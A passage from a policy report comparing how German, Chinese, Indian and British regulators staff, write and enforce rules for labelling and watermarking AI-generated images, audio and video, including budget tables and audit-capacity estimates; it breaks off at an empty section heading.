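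The law settles the question of legal authority that has held back the FCC. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI systems unless the law names another authority, and its role includes enforcing the transparency duties, including marking. It can buy products anonymously, enter business premises during working hours, and carry out some inspections remotely through a company's programming interface. It can also hire outside technical help. An inspector with these powers can demand access to a private watermark detector, which the Maastricht researchers could not do.

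### Who checks what

Several authorities share the work:

- The Bundesnetzagentur checks AI systems that the law does not assign to another authority.
- The state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting and online media independently of the government, are responsible when media companies use AI for journalism or advertising.
- BaFin, the financial regulator, covers AI that supervised firms use directly in their financial business.
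- The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. It also covers systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems placed inside very large platforms.

Suppose a private television station illustrates its news with an AI-made picture of a flooded street and posts the clip on a large social network. The state media authority checks whether the station labelled the picture. If the company behind the image generator also built the model, the AI Office checks whether the generator marked the picture. If the company uses somebody else's model, the Bundesnetzagentur checks the marking. The European Commission supervises the social network under the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law.

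The AI Office is therefore mainly responsible for the best-known products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Bundesnetzagentur oversees the many smaller services that run on other companies' models, and these seem to need more checking. In the Maastricht study, such services marked their pictures much less often than companies with their own models did. Some did not disclose whose model they used, so the two authorities would have to find out who built it to know which of them was responsible.

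Germany gave the media authorities their role to protect press freedom, because a federal agency should not supervise how newsrooms work. As a result, more bodies need to understand the technology. The Bundestag bill puts the state media authorities' combined cost at €621,000 a year, which would not pay for a testing laboratory in each state. The Bundesnetzagentur's new coordination centre could help them, because a parliamentary committee added providing training and test recommendations to its tasks. The centre could write one German test protocol for AI marks and share it.

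### Posts and money

The Bundestag's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026), the government's answer to questions from the opposition party AfD, gives the agency's size before the new law. On 1 January 2026 the agency had about 3,033 full-time equivalent staff, up from 2,717 four years earlier. About 1,283 worked on telecoms, including 34, or about 1 per cent of the agency, on the platform and AI laws combined. The government said the agency had no AI Act tasks yet, so most of the 34 were probably working on platforms.

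The bill's estimate for the AI Act was 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts in areas such as personnel and procurement. Parliament's digital committee then widened the agency's tasks, which added two specialist posts, according to *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026). The committee's changes included stronger coordination between federal and state authorities and a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, but none concerned the marking of content.

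| Budget line for the Bundesnetzagentur | Government's bill | After the committee's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, per year | €3.678 million | €3.889 million |
| Staff-related materials, per year | €1.137 million | €1.206 million |
| Overheads, per year | €1.416 million | €1.498 million |
| Other running costs, per year | €6.3 million | €6.5 million |
| One-off costs | €3 million | €7 million |

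The estimated yearly need now totals about €13.1 million, but this does not guarantee that the agency has filled the posts. The ministries have to cover the extra posts and money in their own budgets, and they settle the details in each year's budget negotiations.

The headline number also overstates how many people will test anything. The bill estimates the working time for each task in minutes. If one post is worth 1,600 hours a year, the times add up to the 43 posts in the bill, and they divide as follows (rounded):

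| Task | Posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 17.8 |
| Handling complaints | 5.8 |
| Approving tests of high-risk AI in real conditions | 5.8 |
| Coordination centre | 4.0 |
| Regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI under supervision | 3.3 |
| Promoting innovation | 1.9 |
| Contact point for the EU and the public | 1.8 |
| Fines | 1.7 |
| Authorising private assessment bodies | 1.0 |

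These figures include support staff. If those staff are spread evenly, market surveillance has fewer than 14 specialists, who must also look for banned uses of AI and check high-risk systems in workplaces, schools and infrastructure. The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology has 71 positions, and private laboratories do nearly all of its routine testing.

According to the bill, market surveillance needs tools such as test software or laboratories. But its cost estimate assigns the €3 million of one-off costs to setting up an IT system, and the €4.1 million of yearly running costs for surveillance to operating that system, training staff and networking. It lists no test equipment. The same bill sets aside €850,000 for another federal body, which advises the security services on AI, to buy equipment such as powerful workstations and specialised analysis tools. The Bundesnetzagentur may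 be able to pay for test software from its IT money, since a watermark audit needs mostly ordinary computing. A reference collection of photographs, recordings and texts whose origin is certain would cost more, and the estimate does not mention one.

### What the staff can do

The AfD's members also asked what qualifications the people supervising the platform and AI laws had. In its answer of 2 February 2026, the government listed law, economics, IT, social science, communication studies and political science for platforms. It said it could not yet answer for AI because parliament had not passed the AI law. That was procedurally fair, but the marking duty was only six months away, and an agency that waits for a law before defining its jobs will start recruiting after the duty begins.

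The bill cites an expected shortage of AI specialists as a reason to concentrate the work in one agency rather than have several compete for the same people. According to the bill, in-house staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialisation in particular areas of AI, so the coordination centre will need outside experts at first. The government expects this need to shrink as staff learn. Outside experts could design a good test of watermarks, but many of the people who know watermarking best work for companies that sell it, so the agency would have to check for conflicts of interest.

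The same questioners pointed out that the agency's draft budget for 2026 had fallen by €13 million to €303 million and asked whether this would weaken its digital supervision. The government said the changes had almost nothing to do with digital policy and that the agency would keep working effectively by setting clear priorities, improving its procedures, and using AI and digital tools.

AI tools could help a lot with marking. Software can generate pictures, alter them, run them through a detector and count the errors with little human effort. It can also sort complaints. It helps much less when a company disputes the result, because someone then has to explain to a court why the agency chose those alterations and why the error rate was too high.

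### What this staff could audit in a year

No official estimate exists of how many AI marking systems the agency could check, so the following calculation rests on three assumptions:

1. Market surveillance has about 13.7 specialists working 1,600 hours each, or roughly 22,000 hours a year.
2. One fifth of that time, 4,400 hours, goes to marking, with the rest going to banned and high-risk uses.
3. A full audit takes 200 hours of staff time. This covers getting access, preparing samples, examining errors, hearing the company's side and writing the decision. The software and the reference collection already exist.

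On these assumptions the agency could complete 22 full audits a year. Auditing the 40 generators in the Maastricht sample that did not run on their company's own model would take nearly two years, and many of them would have changed models by then.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Doubling the share of time for marking gives 44 audits, and halving it gives 11. If a company let inspectors submit files only by hand, at one a minute, the roughly 24,000 checks needed for a false positive limit of 1 per cent would add 400 hours to each audit. The agency would then finish about seven audits a year, so the power to test through a programming interface matters as much as several extra posts. The agency would also finish fewer audits in the first year, because somebody has to build the software and the collection.

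A quick check takes far less time than a full audit. An inspector could request a few pictures from a generator, look for both kinds of mark, and confirm that a working public detector exists. At four hours per check, a quarter of the marking time would cover 275 generators, and the remaining hours would still allow 16 full audits. Quick checks are probably the better use of the Bundesnetzagentur's time for the smaller services it supervises, because the most common fault in the Maastricht study was the lack of any mark, which is also easy to prove.

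The agency therefore appears to have enough staff to enforce the basic duty to mark, but too few to settle how robust a mark must be. To settle that, the AI Office and the other member states would need to share tests and results. German law provides for part of this by requiring the agency to inform the Commission and the other member states of any breach it finds that extends beyond Germany.

### Critics from both directions

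Parliament disagreed over whether the law created too much supervision or too little. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records the positions in the digital committee. The AfD objected to €49 million of extra yearly costs across all levels of government, and to splitting responsibility between six federal authorities and authorities in 16 states. It added that the Bundesrat, which represents the states, had complained of duplication and fragmentation. The Greens thought the supervision too weak and under-resourced. They asked for enough staff, hired promptly, a research budget for the coordination centre, and consistent enforcement of the duty to label deepfakes. The committee rejected their motion.

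Both complaints have some merit. About €33 million of the €49 million falls on the states, so the total is a poor guide to costs at the Bundesnetzagentur, whose own team is small. The Normenkontrollrat, an independent body that reviews the cost of German legislation, found the estimates reasonable but unusually uncertain, and urged the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real cost soon. It also recommended reviewing whether so many authorities should share the supervision.

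The industry associations Bitkom and the German AI Association sent experts to the committee's hearing on 23 March 2026, as did the federation of consumer organisations and AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. The governing parties then added a committee of federal and state authorities to make interpretation more uniform, and brought forward the first review of the system. The Greens said these changes reflected too little of the experts' advice. The government had stated in the bill that no submission from an interest group had substantially shaped the text.

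The agency has to police AI companies and also advise them, run a sandbox for them and promote innovation. Its president, Klaus Müller, described it as an "enabler" for the whole AI ecosystem when the law took effect. Advice can improve compliance, especially among small firms that do not know the rules. But advice and enforcement compete for the same scarce specialists, and parliament asked for performance measures only for the advice. The agency therefore has a reason to favour advice, since it must report how useful companies find its help but not how many generators it has tested.

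The committee partly corrected this. The original bill would have judged the system by whether it was friendly to innovation and light on bureaucracy. The final law adds effectiveness as a criterion and requires the government to consider the views of consumer organisations as well as companies. The first review is due within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and the second within three years. A count of audits, missing marks and corrections would make the first review much more informative.

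Enforcement of the marking rules is also less politically independent than the work of some other parts of the agency. The unit that supervises platforms takes no instructions from the government, and the law creates an independent chamber for some sensitive uses of AI, such as policing. The ordinary part of the agency handles marking, and the digital ministry oversees the substance of its work, although the AI Act requires all such authorities to act impartially. This does not show that the ministry would interfere, but a minister who wanted to spare a German AI company could do so more easily than in a platform case.

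### The first months, and other countries

The agency had little experience with marking AI content when the duty began. Its AI help desk opened in July 2025 and had received 55 enquiries from companies and public bodies by January 2026. Only three concerned transparency, while 16 concerned the AI Act in general and 11 the duty to train staff in using AI. In its role as platform regulator, the agency had sanctioned no company by February 2026, though it had received 884 complaints in 2024 alone. Its powers over platforms cover companies based or legally represented in Germany, which excludes most of the largest platforms, so the lack of sanctions is weak evidence that the agency is reluctant to punish.

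The agency could act against newer generators for missing marks from August 2026, but against most established ones only from 2 December 2026, because existing products have a grace period.

Other governments turned to communications regulators too. In 2025, Ireland included its telecoms regulator, ComReg, and its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in a long list of authorities. Lithuania chose its communications regulator as its main market surveillance authority. Few of these countries have an agency of 3,000 people. If Germany can spare fewer than 14 specialists for all AI market surveillance, smaller states will probably have to use German tests or rely on the companies' own reports.

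## China and India: labelling rules written by government

Government bodies in China and India wrote compulsory labelling rules, whereas the EU relies on a voluntary code for the details of marking. The Chinese rules set the minimum height of the lettering on a label and the name of each metadata field, while the Indian rules require permanent metadata as far as feasible and specify no format.

### What China's standard requires

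On 14 March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published labelling measures jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The measures took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the standard. It describes mandatory standards as having almost the force of law, and sometimes mattering more in practice to compliance staff because they give concrete instructions.

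The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the official text, sets out visible labels for each medium:

| Content | Visible label |
|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small corner mark reading "AI", at the start, end or middle |
| Images | Words at an edge or corner, at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side |
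| Audio | A spoken notice at normal speed, or the letters "AI" in Morse code, at the start, end or middle |
| Video | Words at an edge or corner of the opening picture, with the same minimum height, for at least two seconds |

These requirements are about as easy to check as a limit on radio power. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel video, the lettering must be at least 54 pixels high, and any two inspectors would measure it the same way. But the label is required only at the beginning of a video, so anyone can remove it by trimming the first few seconds.

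The hidden label is a short string in the file's metadata under the name "AIGC", for AI-generated content. One field is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if someone suspects it is. Other fields identify the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it, along with each company's reference number for the item. A file may contain only one record, which keeps only the latest platform. If a video passes through three apps, an investigator who finds it on the third can see which company generated it but not which other apps carried it.

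The standard does not require a digital signature on this record. It reserves two optional fields for security data, and its example signature is 40 characters long, the length of a common type of hash and much shorter than an ordinary digital signature. If a company stored a plain hash, anyone who edited the record could compute a new one to match. If the company used a secret key, outsiders could not check the result without its help. C2PA addresses this with certificates and a trust list, and the Chinese standard has no equivalent.

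Watermarks are optional under China's rules. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained why in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu accepts that watermarks are robust but considers them too complex for the many small and medium-sized websites that have to comply.

### What Chinese platforms must do

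In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted a video of a new Maybach. AI had made the clip, and Wang owned a cheap van. Old friends rang to ask for loans, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). If Wang had posted the clip a month later, the platform would have had to check the file's metadata and act on what it found. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a translation of the measures, gives the three possible outcomes:

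- If the hidden label identifies the clip as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so.
- If the clip has no hidden label but Wang declares that AI made it, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated.
- If Wang declares nothing but the platform notices a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects AI generation.

In all three cases the platform also adds its own name and reference number to the metadata.

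The scheme works well for people who are careless or showing off, but someone who wants to deceive can delete the metadata, trim the opening and leave the content undeclared. The measures prohibit malicious removal of labels, and tools that help with it, but catching offenders requires other evidence. Yu writes that the rules do not oblige platforms to detect AI content, because many lack the ability.

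Users can also ask an AI service for output with no visible label. The service may agree if it makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The hidden label must stay, so the police could still trace the file, but ordinary viewers would see no label.

### Who drafted the standard

Loeb & Loeb credit the standard to the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a state standards committee, and the market regulator. According to the standard's foreword, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party side of the same organisation as the CAC, proposed the standard and manages it. The CAC therefore controls the standard, and it also led the drafting of the measures and enforces both. This avoids the difficulty the FCC had with the loudness standard, which ATSC controls.

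The foreword does not list any companies or institutes. Yu says that specialists in law, technology and standards contributed throughout and that leading internet platforms tested the system in pilots, but does not identify them. Related documents give some indication of who they may have been. Tsinghua University, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek drafted a general AI guideline that TC260 issued in 2026, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). An industry ministry institute, Zhejiang University, Huawei's cloud business, the speech technology company iFlytek and the video platform Kuaishou helped draft an electronics industry federation's standard on how companies should manage their labelling (CFEII, 2025).

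Yu's reason for leaving out watermarks is convincing for small websites but weak for companies the size of Alibaba. The standard could have required watermarks from only the largest AI companies. Instead, it spared them a burden that the EU code's signatories accept. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies asked for the omission, so it is unclear whether they captured the process.

The state's interests may be a bigger risk than the industry's. In *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next*, Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos (2026) argue that Chinese labels, combined with real-name registration and compulsory logs, make content directly traceable to a person. They call provenance built for this purpose a surveillance tool. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of industry influence, so their test would not cover a government that used a labelling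 rule for its own ends.

TC260 can produce technical text quickly. In late August 2025 it issued six practice guides covering metadata for each medium, ways to protect that metadata, and a framework for detection (MLex, *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content*, 2025). The image guide is dated 28 August, four days before the rules took effect, and covers six groups of file formats, including JPEG and PNG (listed in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*). Companies had almost six months to study the main standard but hardly any time to study the final instructions for labelling particular file types.

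### Enforcement and compliance in China

The CAC has reported large numbers of labelled items. Yu wrote that, four months after the rules took effect, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion items and supplied more than a billion files containing labels. Platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million items.

None of these figures is a compliance rate, because nobody has published how many items should have had a label and did not. The 150 billion items come to only about two per day for each of China's 602 million generative AI users. Most are probably chatbot answers, whose readers already know that they are talking to a machine. The billion files matter more, because people can pass them on to others who may not know that AI made them.

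TC260's secretariat surveyed internet users a month after the rules began. Of respondents, 76.4 per cent had clearly noticed more labels, and 60 per cent thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The survey is useful evidence that labels became visible, though it comes from the body that finalised the standard.

According to Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026), the CAC announced its first major enforcement action in February 2026. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported that the CAC penalised 13,421 accounts and had more than 543,000 items removed. These figures cover invented stories and impersonation of public figures as well as missing labels.

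In March the CAC reported that six platforms had deleted more than 37,000 short videos and added labels to more than 600,000 in a month (MLex, *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown*, 2026). The videos included staged dramas and marketing as well as AI content. The platforms labelled about 16 times as many videos as they deleted, which is sensible if most of the uploaders were careless rather than dishonest. That month the CAC also told 12 large platforms to test and improve their labelling tools (Yicai Global, 2026), so the companies were responsible for the testing.

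On 28 April the CAC announced penalties against three apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI content properly (TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026)). All three belong to ByteDance, which also owns Douyin. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports measures including inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, but mentions no fines. Still, an authority under ByteDance's influence would probably not have publicly named three of its products.

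A broader campaign against AI misuse also began in April. In its first phase the authorities removed more than six million items and acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). By 2 September they had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. These totals measure how much the state deletes and have little to do with whether labels work.

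The campaign also changed what the authorities expect of platforms. In Beijing, they directed platforms to upgrade their content-review systems, and ten large platforms strengthened their detection of manipulated faces and cloned voices. The written rules still do not require detection, but enforcement has become stricter than the text, so a platform that relied on the text alone would now be taking a risk.

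AI-made rumours still spread in China. In November 2026 the police published ten cases from that year, including a fake video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing in Hunan that caused public panic (Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026)). Ten selected cases can't show whether such rumours have become rarer.

Independent researchers could test China's system without much difficulty. The metadata format is public, and they could repeat the upload test that Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran on Western platforms, this time on Douyin or Weibo. They could then delete the metadata from a second batch of files and count how many the platforms still detected. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Inspectors can use the Chinese standard to establish that a label is missing or too small, but the standard has no robustness requirement, so a mark that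 disappears after one screenshot still complies.

### India's draft and the 10 per cent label

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed its rules on 22 October 2025. According to *India's Draft SGI Rules* by DeepStrat, a policy consultancy that filed objections, the ministry wanted to prevent fabricated videos from influencing elections, fake recordings from helping financial criminals and synthetic images from ruining reputations. The draft required "synthetically generated information" (SGI), the rules' term for AI-made or AI-altered content, to carry a visible label covering at least 10 per cent of the content.

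On a picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a 10 per cent label across the full width is 108 pixels high. "AI-generated" in Chinese, at the minimum height in the Chinese standard, would cover about 0.4 per cent of the picture, so India's figure was about 25 times as large. An early Chinese draft on generative AI services had suggested at least 0.3 per cent of the screen, or text 20 pixels high (Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023)).

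DeepStrat, the AI Knowledge Consortium and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, questioned whether the draft was constitutional, feasible or likely to work. The foundation asked the ministry to withdraw it. WITNESS (2025) proposed replacing the large label with icons or similar markings that point to tamper-evident metadata built on open standards. It also wanted the ministry to drop platforms' duty to verify content automatically, because AI detection "is not an exact science". An opinion article in ThePrint warned that platforms afraid of losing their legal immunity would delete too much.

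### The final Indian rules

The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They dropped the 10 per cent figure. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) explains that the rules now require platforms to label AI content "prominently" but do not say how large a label must be. The rules cover only audio and visual content and exempt routine editing such as colour correction and noise reduction.

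The ministry's legal power comes from section 87 of the Information Technology Act 2000, which lets the government make rules under the Act (Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*). The government used this power to turn a draft into binding rules in under four months.

India's provenance requirement is a single clause that tells companies to embed "permanent metadata or other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms", with a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible". WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* points out that the rules do not define technical feasibility, name an open standard or require a digital signature. The identifier records which company's system handled the content, but not what AI did to it.

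Chinese inspectors know to look for a field called "AIGC". In India, one company might use C2PA's signed metadata and another a private tag that only its own software can read. An inspector who found no recognisable mark would have to ask the company whether it was missing or in an unfamiliar format. The word "permanent" in India's rules does not help, because a company could argue that permanence is not technically feasible and that an easily deleted tag is the best it can do.

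Large social media platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, and use automated tools "or other suitable mechanisms" to verify the answers. A platform that knowingly allows content that breaks the rules can lose its immunity for what users post. Alimardani and colleagues write that India is the first country to make platforms' legal protection depend on whether their detection tools work. The rules' wording is slightly looser, since a platform could try to verify answers by reading marks instead of running a classifier. But foreign and open-source generators often add no marks, so in practice platforms will also need classifiers.

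Mistakes would mostly harm users. A platform that misses a fake may lose its immunity, but one that removes a genuine video faces no penalty under the rules and need not notify the user or hear an appeal. After pilots with large platforms, the CAC decided against compulsory detection for technical reasons. India imposed a duty to verify without publishing a maximum error rate for the tools.

Alimardani and colleagues use a case from Iran to show a limit of detection. Somebody used AI tools to sharpen a blurry video image of a protester in Tehran. The scene was real, but the government pointed to the visible traces of AI and dismissed it as a fabrication. A detector would have correctly detected the AI editing, which would have supported the government's claim. A record of the edit, with the original attached, would have helped the protesters.

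The three writers work for WITNESS, so their article and the organisation's own statement amount to one criticism rather than two. Both texts recommend C2PA's standard, and Castellanos co-chairs a C2PA task force. The rules' wording confirms their points about missing formats and signatures. An opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, *From draft to notification* (2026), also favours interoperable provenance standards over compliance mandates alone. Alimardani and colleagues are too generous in calling China's standard "technically secured", since it leaves the security fields optional.

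### What has happened in India since February

India's final rules cut the time platforms have to obey takedown orders from between 24 and 36 hours to three hours, or two for intimate images. They also contained provisions that were not in the public draft. According to WITNESS, platforms must screen synthetic content for breaches of any Indian law before publication, and may disclose a user's identity to a person who claims to be a victim.

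The government soon proposed amendments that went further. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (April 2026) criticises them and notes that Indian courts have suspended earlier parts of the same rules, including a planned government unit and a code of ethics for digital news. The ministry's authority to write labelling rules is therefore broad but open to challenge, whereas no court has restrained the CAC in this field.

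India seems to have published no count of labelled items, no audit of platforms and no test of the metadata. The CAC's figures are incomplete, but they give outsiders more to dispute. An Indian inspector would first have to decide what "prominently" and "technically feasible" mean, and the ministry could make that much easier by publishing a list of accepted formats.

### Capture or correction

Most of the evidence suggests that the ministry dropped the 10 per cent label to correct its own rule. That evidence is indirect, because the ministry does not seem to have explained the change. Platforms disliked the label, so removing it can also look like a concession to industry.

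Dropping the 10 per cent label-size requirement does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. WITNESS and the Internet Freedom Foundation, which gain nothing from smaller labels, both objected to the draft, and WITNESS called the requirement impractical and welcomed its removal. The requirement would have spoiled much harmless work, such as advertisements and children's animations, and a dishonest user could still have cropped the label off. The final rules also gave platforms much shorter deadlines and a new duty to screen uploads, which a ministry controlled by the platforms would not have done.

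The correction went too far, however. The 10 per cent rule was the only requirement in the draft that an inspector could have checked by measurement, and the ministry replaced it with wording that set no minimum size. A smaller percentage would have met the objection and kept the rule measurable. China's minimum of 5 per cent of the shortest side was already in force.

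## Ofcom in the United Kingdom: technical research without a provenance mandate

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has tested watermarks itself but has no clear power to make AI companies use them, whereas India's ministry could write binding labelling rules but published no test for them.

Ofcom's remit extends beyond telecoms and broadcasting to post, video on demand and search engines, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). Ofcom investigated nearly 100 online services and imposed 18 fines in the year to March 2026, its first with full powers over online safety.

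In 2025 Ofcom employed more than 100 technology experts, 60 of whom focused on AI, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26*, a summary of the regulator's plan. Those 60 AI experts are more than four times the 14 or so specialists that Germany's bill allows for all AI market surveillance. But they work across all of Ofcom's responsibilities, so their number is only weak evidence of how many could test a watermark.

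### What the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on search engines and on services where users share content, and it regulates the sharing of some deepfakes, such as intimate images of real people. But it does not mention watermarking or regulate the companies that develop and host AI models, according to MLex's *UK online safety regulator issues interim watermarking ‘recommendations’ for tech, AI platforms* (2024). So when Ofcom suggested that companies add invisible watermarks and visible labels to AI content, it could only encourage AI developers to follow its advice.

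Political deepfakes are another gap. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, finds it unclear whether Ofcom, the Electoral Commission or neither is responsible for manipulative political content made with AI. In April 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the government would issue guidance to help social media companies adopt C2PA's standard. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the Act was the main law against misinformation and required platforms to remove illegal misinformation (Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025)). That duty does not cover most AI-generated content, which is legal.

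Ofcom may still be able to promote AI marks indirectly. Its codes of practice can recommend kinds of technology for finding illegal content, so it could perhaps recommend that large platforms check for AI marks when they look for illegal deepfakes. This would not bind the companies that make image generators, and the check would miss deepfakes that arrive without a mark.

### The 2025 paper on attribution measures

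In July 2025 Ofcom published a discussion paper on four "attribution measures", its term for ways of telling people where content came from. The evidence included a literature review, expert interviews, a survey of and interviews with online platform users, and Ofcom's own tests of openly available watermarking tools (Ofcom, *Deepfake Defences 2*, 2025). Ofcom ran three of these tests (Ofcom, *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?*, 2025).

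Ofcom saw some value in all four measures:

- Watermarks can help, but Ofcom's tests showed that basic edits often strip them. Detection software would work more easily if watermarks followed interoperable standards.
- Provenance metadata can also help, but people can remove or manipulate it.
- AI labels should tell people how AI was used as well as whether it was used, without overwhelming them with detail. Platforms would confuse people less if they all used similar labels.
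- Context annotations are notes that users or trusted organisations add to disputed content. Ofcom considered them useful but did not want platforms to leave the job of spotting deepfakes to users.

*Deepfakes*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, adds that platforms should use labels and annotations to inform their own moderation. Ofcom also warned against sweeping claims, because the technology is changing quickly.

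The watermark tests matter most for judging Ofcom's capacity. Ofcom's staff chose the tools, made the edits and saw the results themselves, so no company could influence what they found. The finding is plausible, since Reuters later found that Meta's detector missed more than half of Meta's own images after one ordinary edit. But the tests covered tools that anyone can download, so they are weaker evidence about the private watermarks in commercial products.

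Ofcom's survey found that 85 per cent of adults supported platforms attaching AI labels to content, but only 34 per cent had ever seen one. Demand is probably lower than the first figure, because approving of a label takes no effort. The second figure depends on memory, and some people may have scrolled past labels without noticing. The gap is still large enough to suggest that voluntary labelling had reached few people by mid-2025.

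Ofcom states that regulated services do not have to adopt the paper's measures, although it will draw on the findings when it makes policy and supervises platforms.

### Hash matching instead of provenance

Ofcom's main steps against deepfakes since then have instead relied on hash matching, the database form of fingerprinting. In May 2026 Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom suggested an outside database such as StopNCII. Unlike the hashes in C2PA's manifests, the hashes in such a database also match similar versions of an image.

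In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place. In November it strengthened its rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). The new rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The IWF works to remove such material and contributed evidence to the rules.

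Hash matching treats photographs and AI-made pictures alike. This works well for fake nudes, because the victim needs platforms to remove the picture whether or not they know which software made it. But hash matching misses a new deepfake until someone reports it and adds it to the database. It also helps much less with fraud and political deception, where the question is often whether a recording is genuine. Ofcom does not seem to have recommended or required any provenance mark for those cases.

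### Minimum standards for detection software

The best evidence of Ofcom's ability to write a technical standard comes from its work on software that targets terrorism content and child sexual abuse material. The Act lets Ofcom order a platform or search engine to use such software by sending it a "Technology Notice". Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must first accredit the software as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom advises on those standards, but the Secretary of State, a government minister, approves and publishes them.

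Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out draft standards for a document-based audit of technology that detects terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The standards have 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Developers answer questions about each objective and supply evidence. An assessor gives each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or appears misleading.

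The points become scores out of 100. Software must score at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, 60 on each principle and 60 overall. If the performance objective had five questions, a developer with excellent evidence on four and none on the fifth would earn 20 of 25 points, a score of 80, and pass that objective. A developer with partial evidence on every question would score 20.

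Ofcom's draft defines the false positive rate exactly, which the EU code did not do for its "error rate". But like the EU code, the draft sets no maximum, so two assessors could disagree about whether a rate was good enough. This is defensible because an acceptable rate depends on where the software runs, and Ofcom would consider the particular service before issuing a notice. Still, the score mostly measures how well a developer has documented its tests.

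The overall scoring threshold has no effect, because software that scores at least 60 on each of the four principles also scores at least 60 on any weighted average of them. The fairness principle has a larger gap, because developers who built their software without access to the underlying data can ask Ofcom to leave out certain objectives, including the two on bias and data processing. The fairness score would then depend on whether people can understand the software's decisions, with no evidence about whether it treats different groups alike.

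A provenance rule could copy one feature of the standards. The minister does not approve the questions, so Ofcom can change them itself. If people found a new way to evade detection, Ofcom could ask developers about it without waiting for a new standard. The FCC, by contrast, needs a formal decision to move the telephone industry to a newer edition of the signing documents.

### The case for independent testing

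In December 2024 Ofcom consulted on following the audit with a second stage of independent testing, in which Ofcom or a third party would run competing products on the same data. In May 2026 it rejected mandatory independent testing and recommended the audit alone, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

In between, Ofcom had hired the consultancy PUBLIC to estimate the costs. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) contains its figures:

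| Cost | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year, one-off | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. It thought independent testing could make the scheme more robust but might discourage developers from applying. The test data was a harder problem, because few organisations may lawfully handle child abuse images and a testing centre would need very tight security.

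These obstacles are much smaller for AI marks, because the test pictures are legal to make and possess. Ofcom's rejection of independent testing for abuse material is therefore a poor reason to rely on company documents in a provenance audit.

### What respondents wanted

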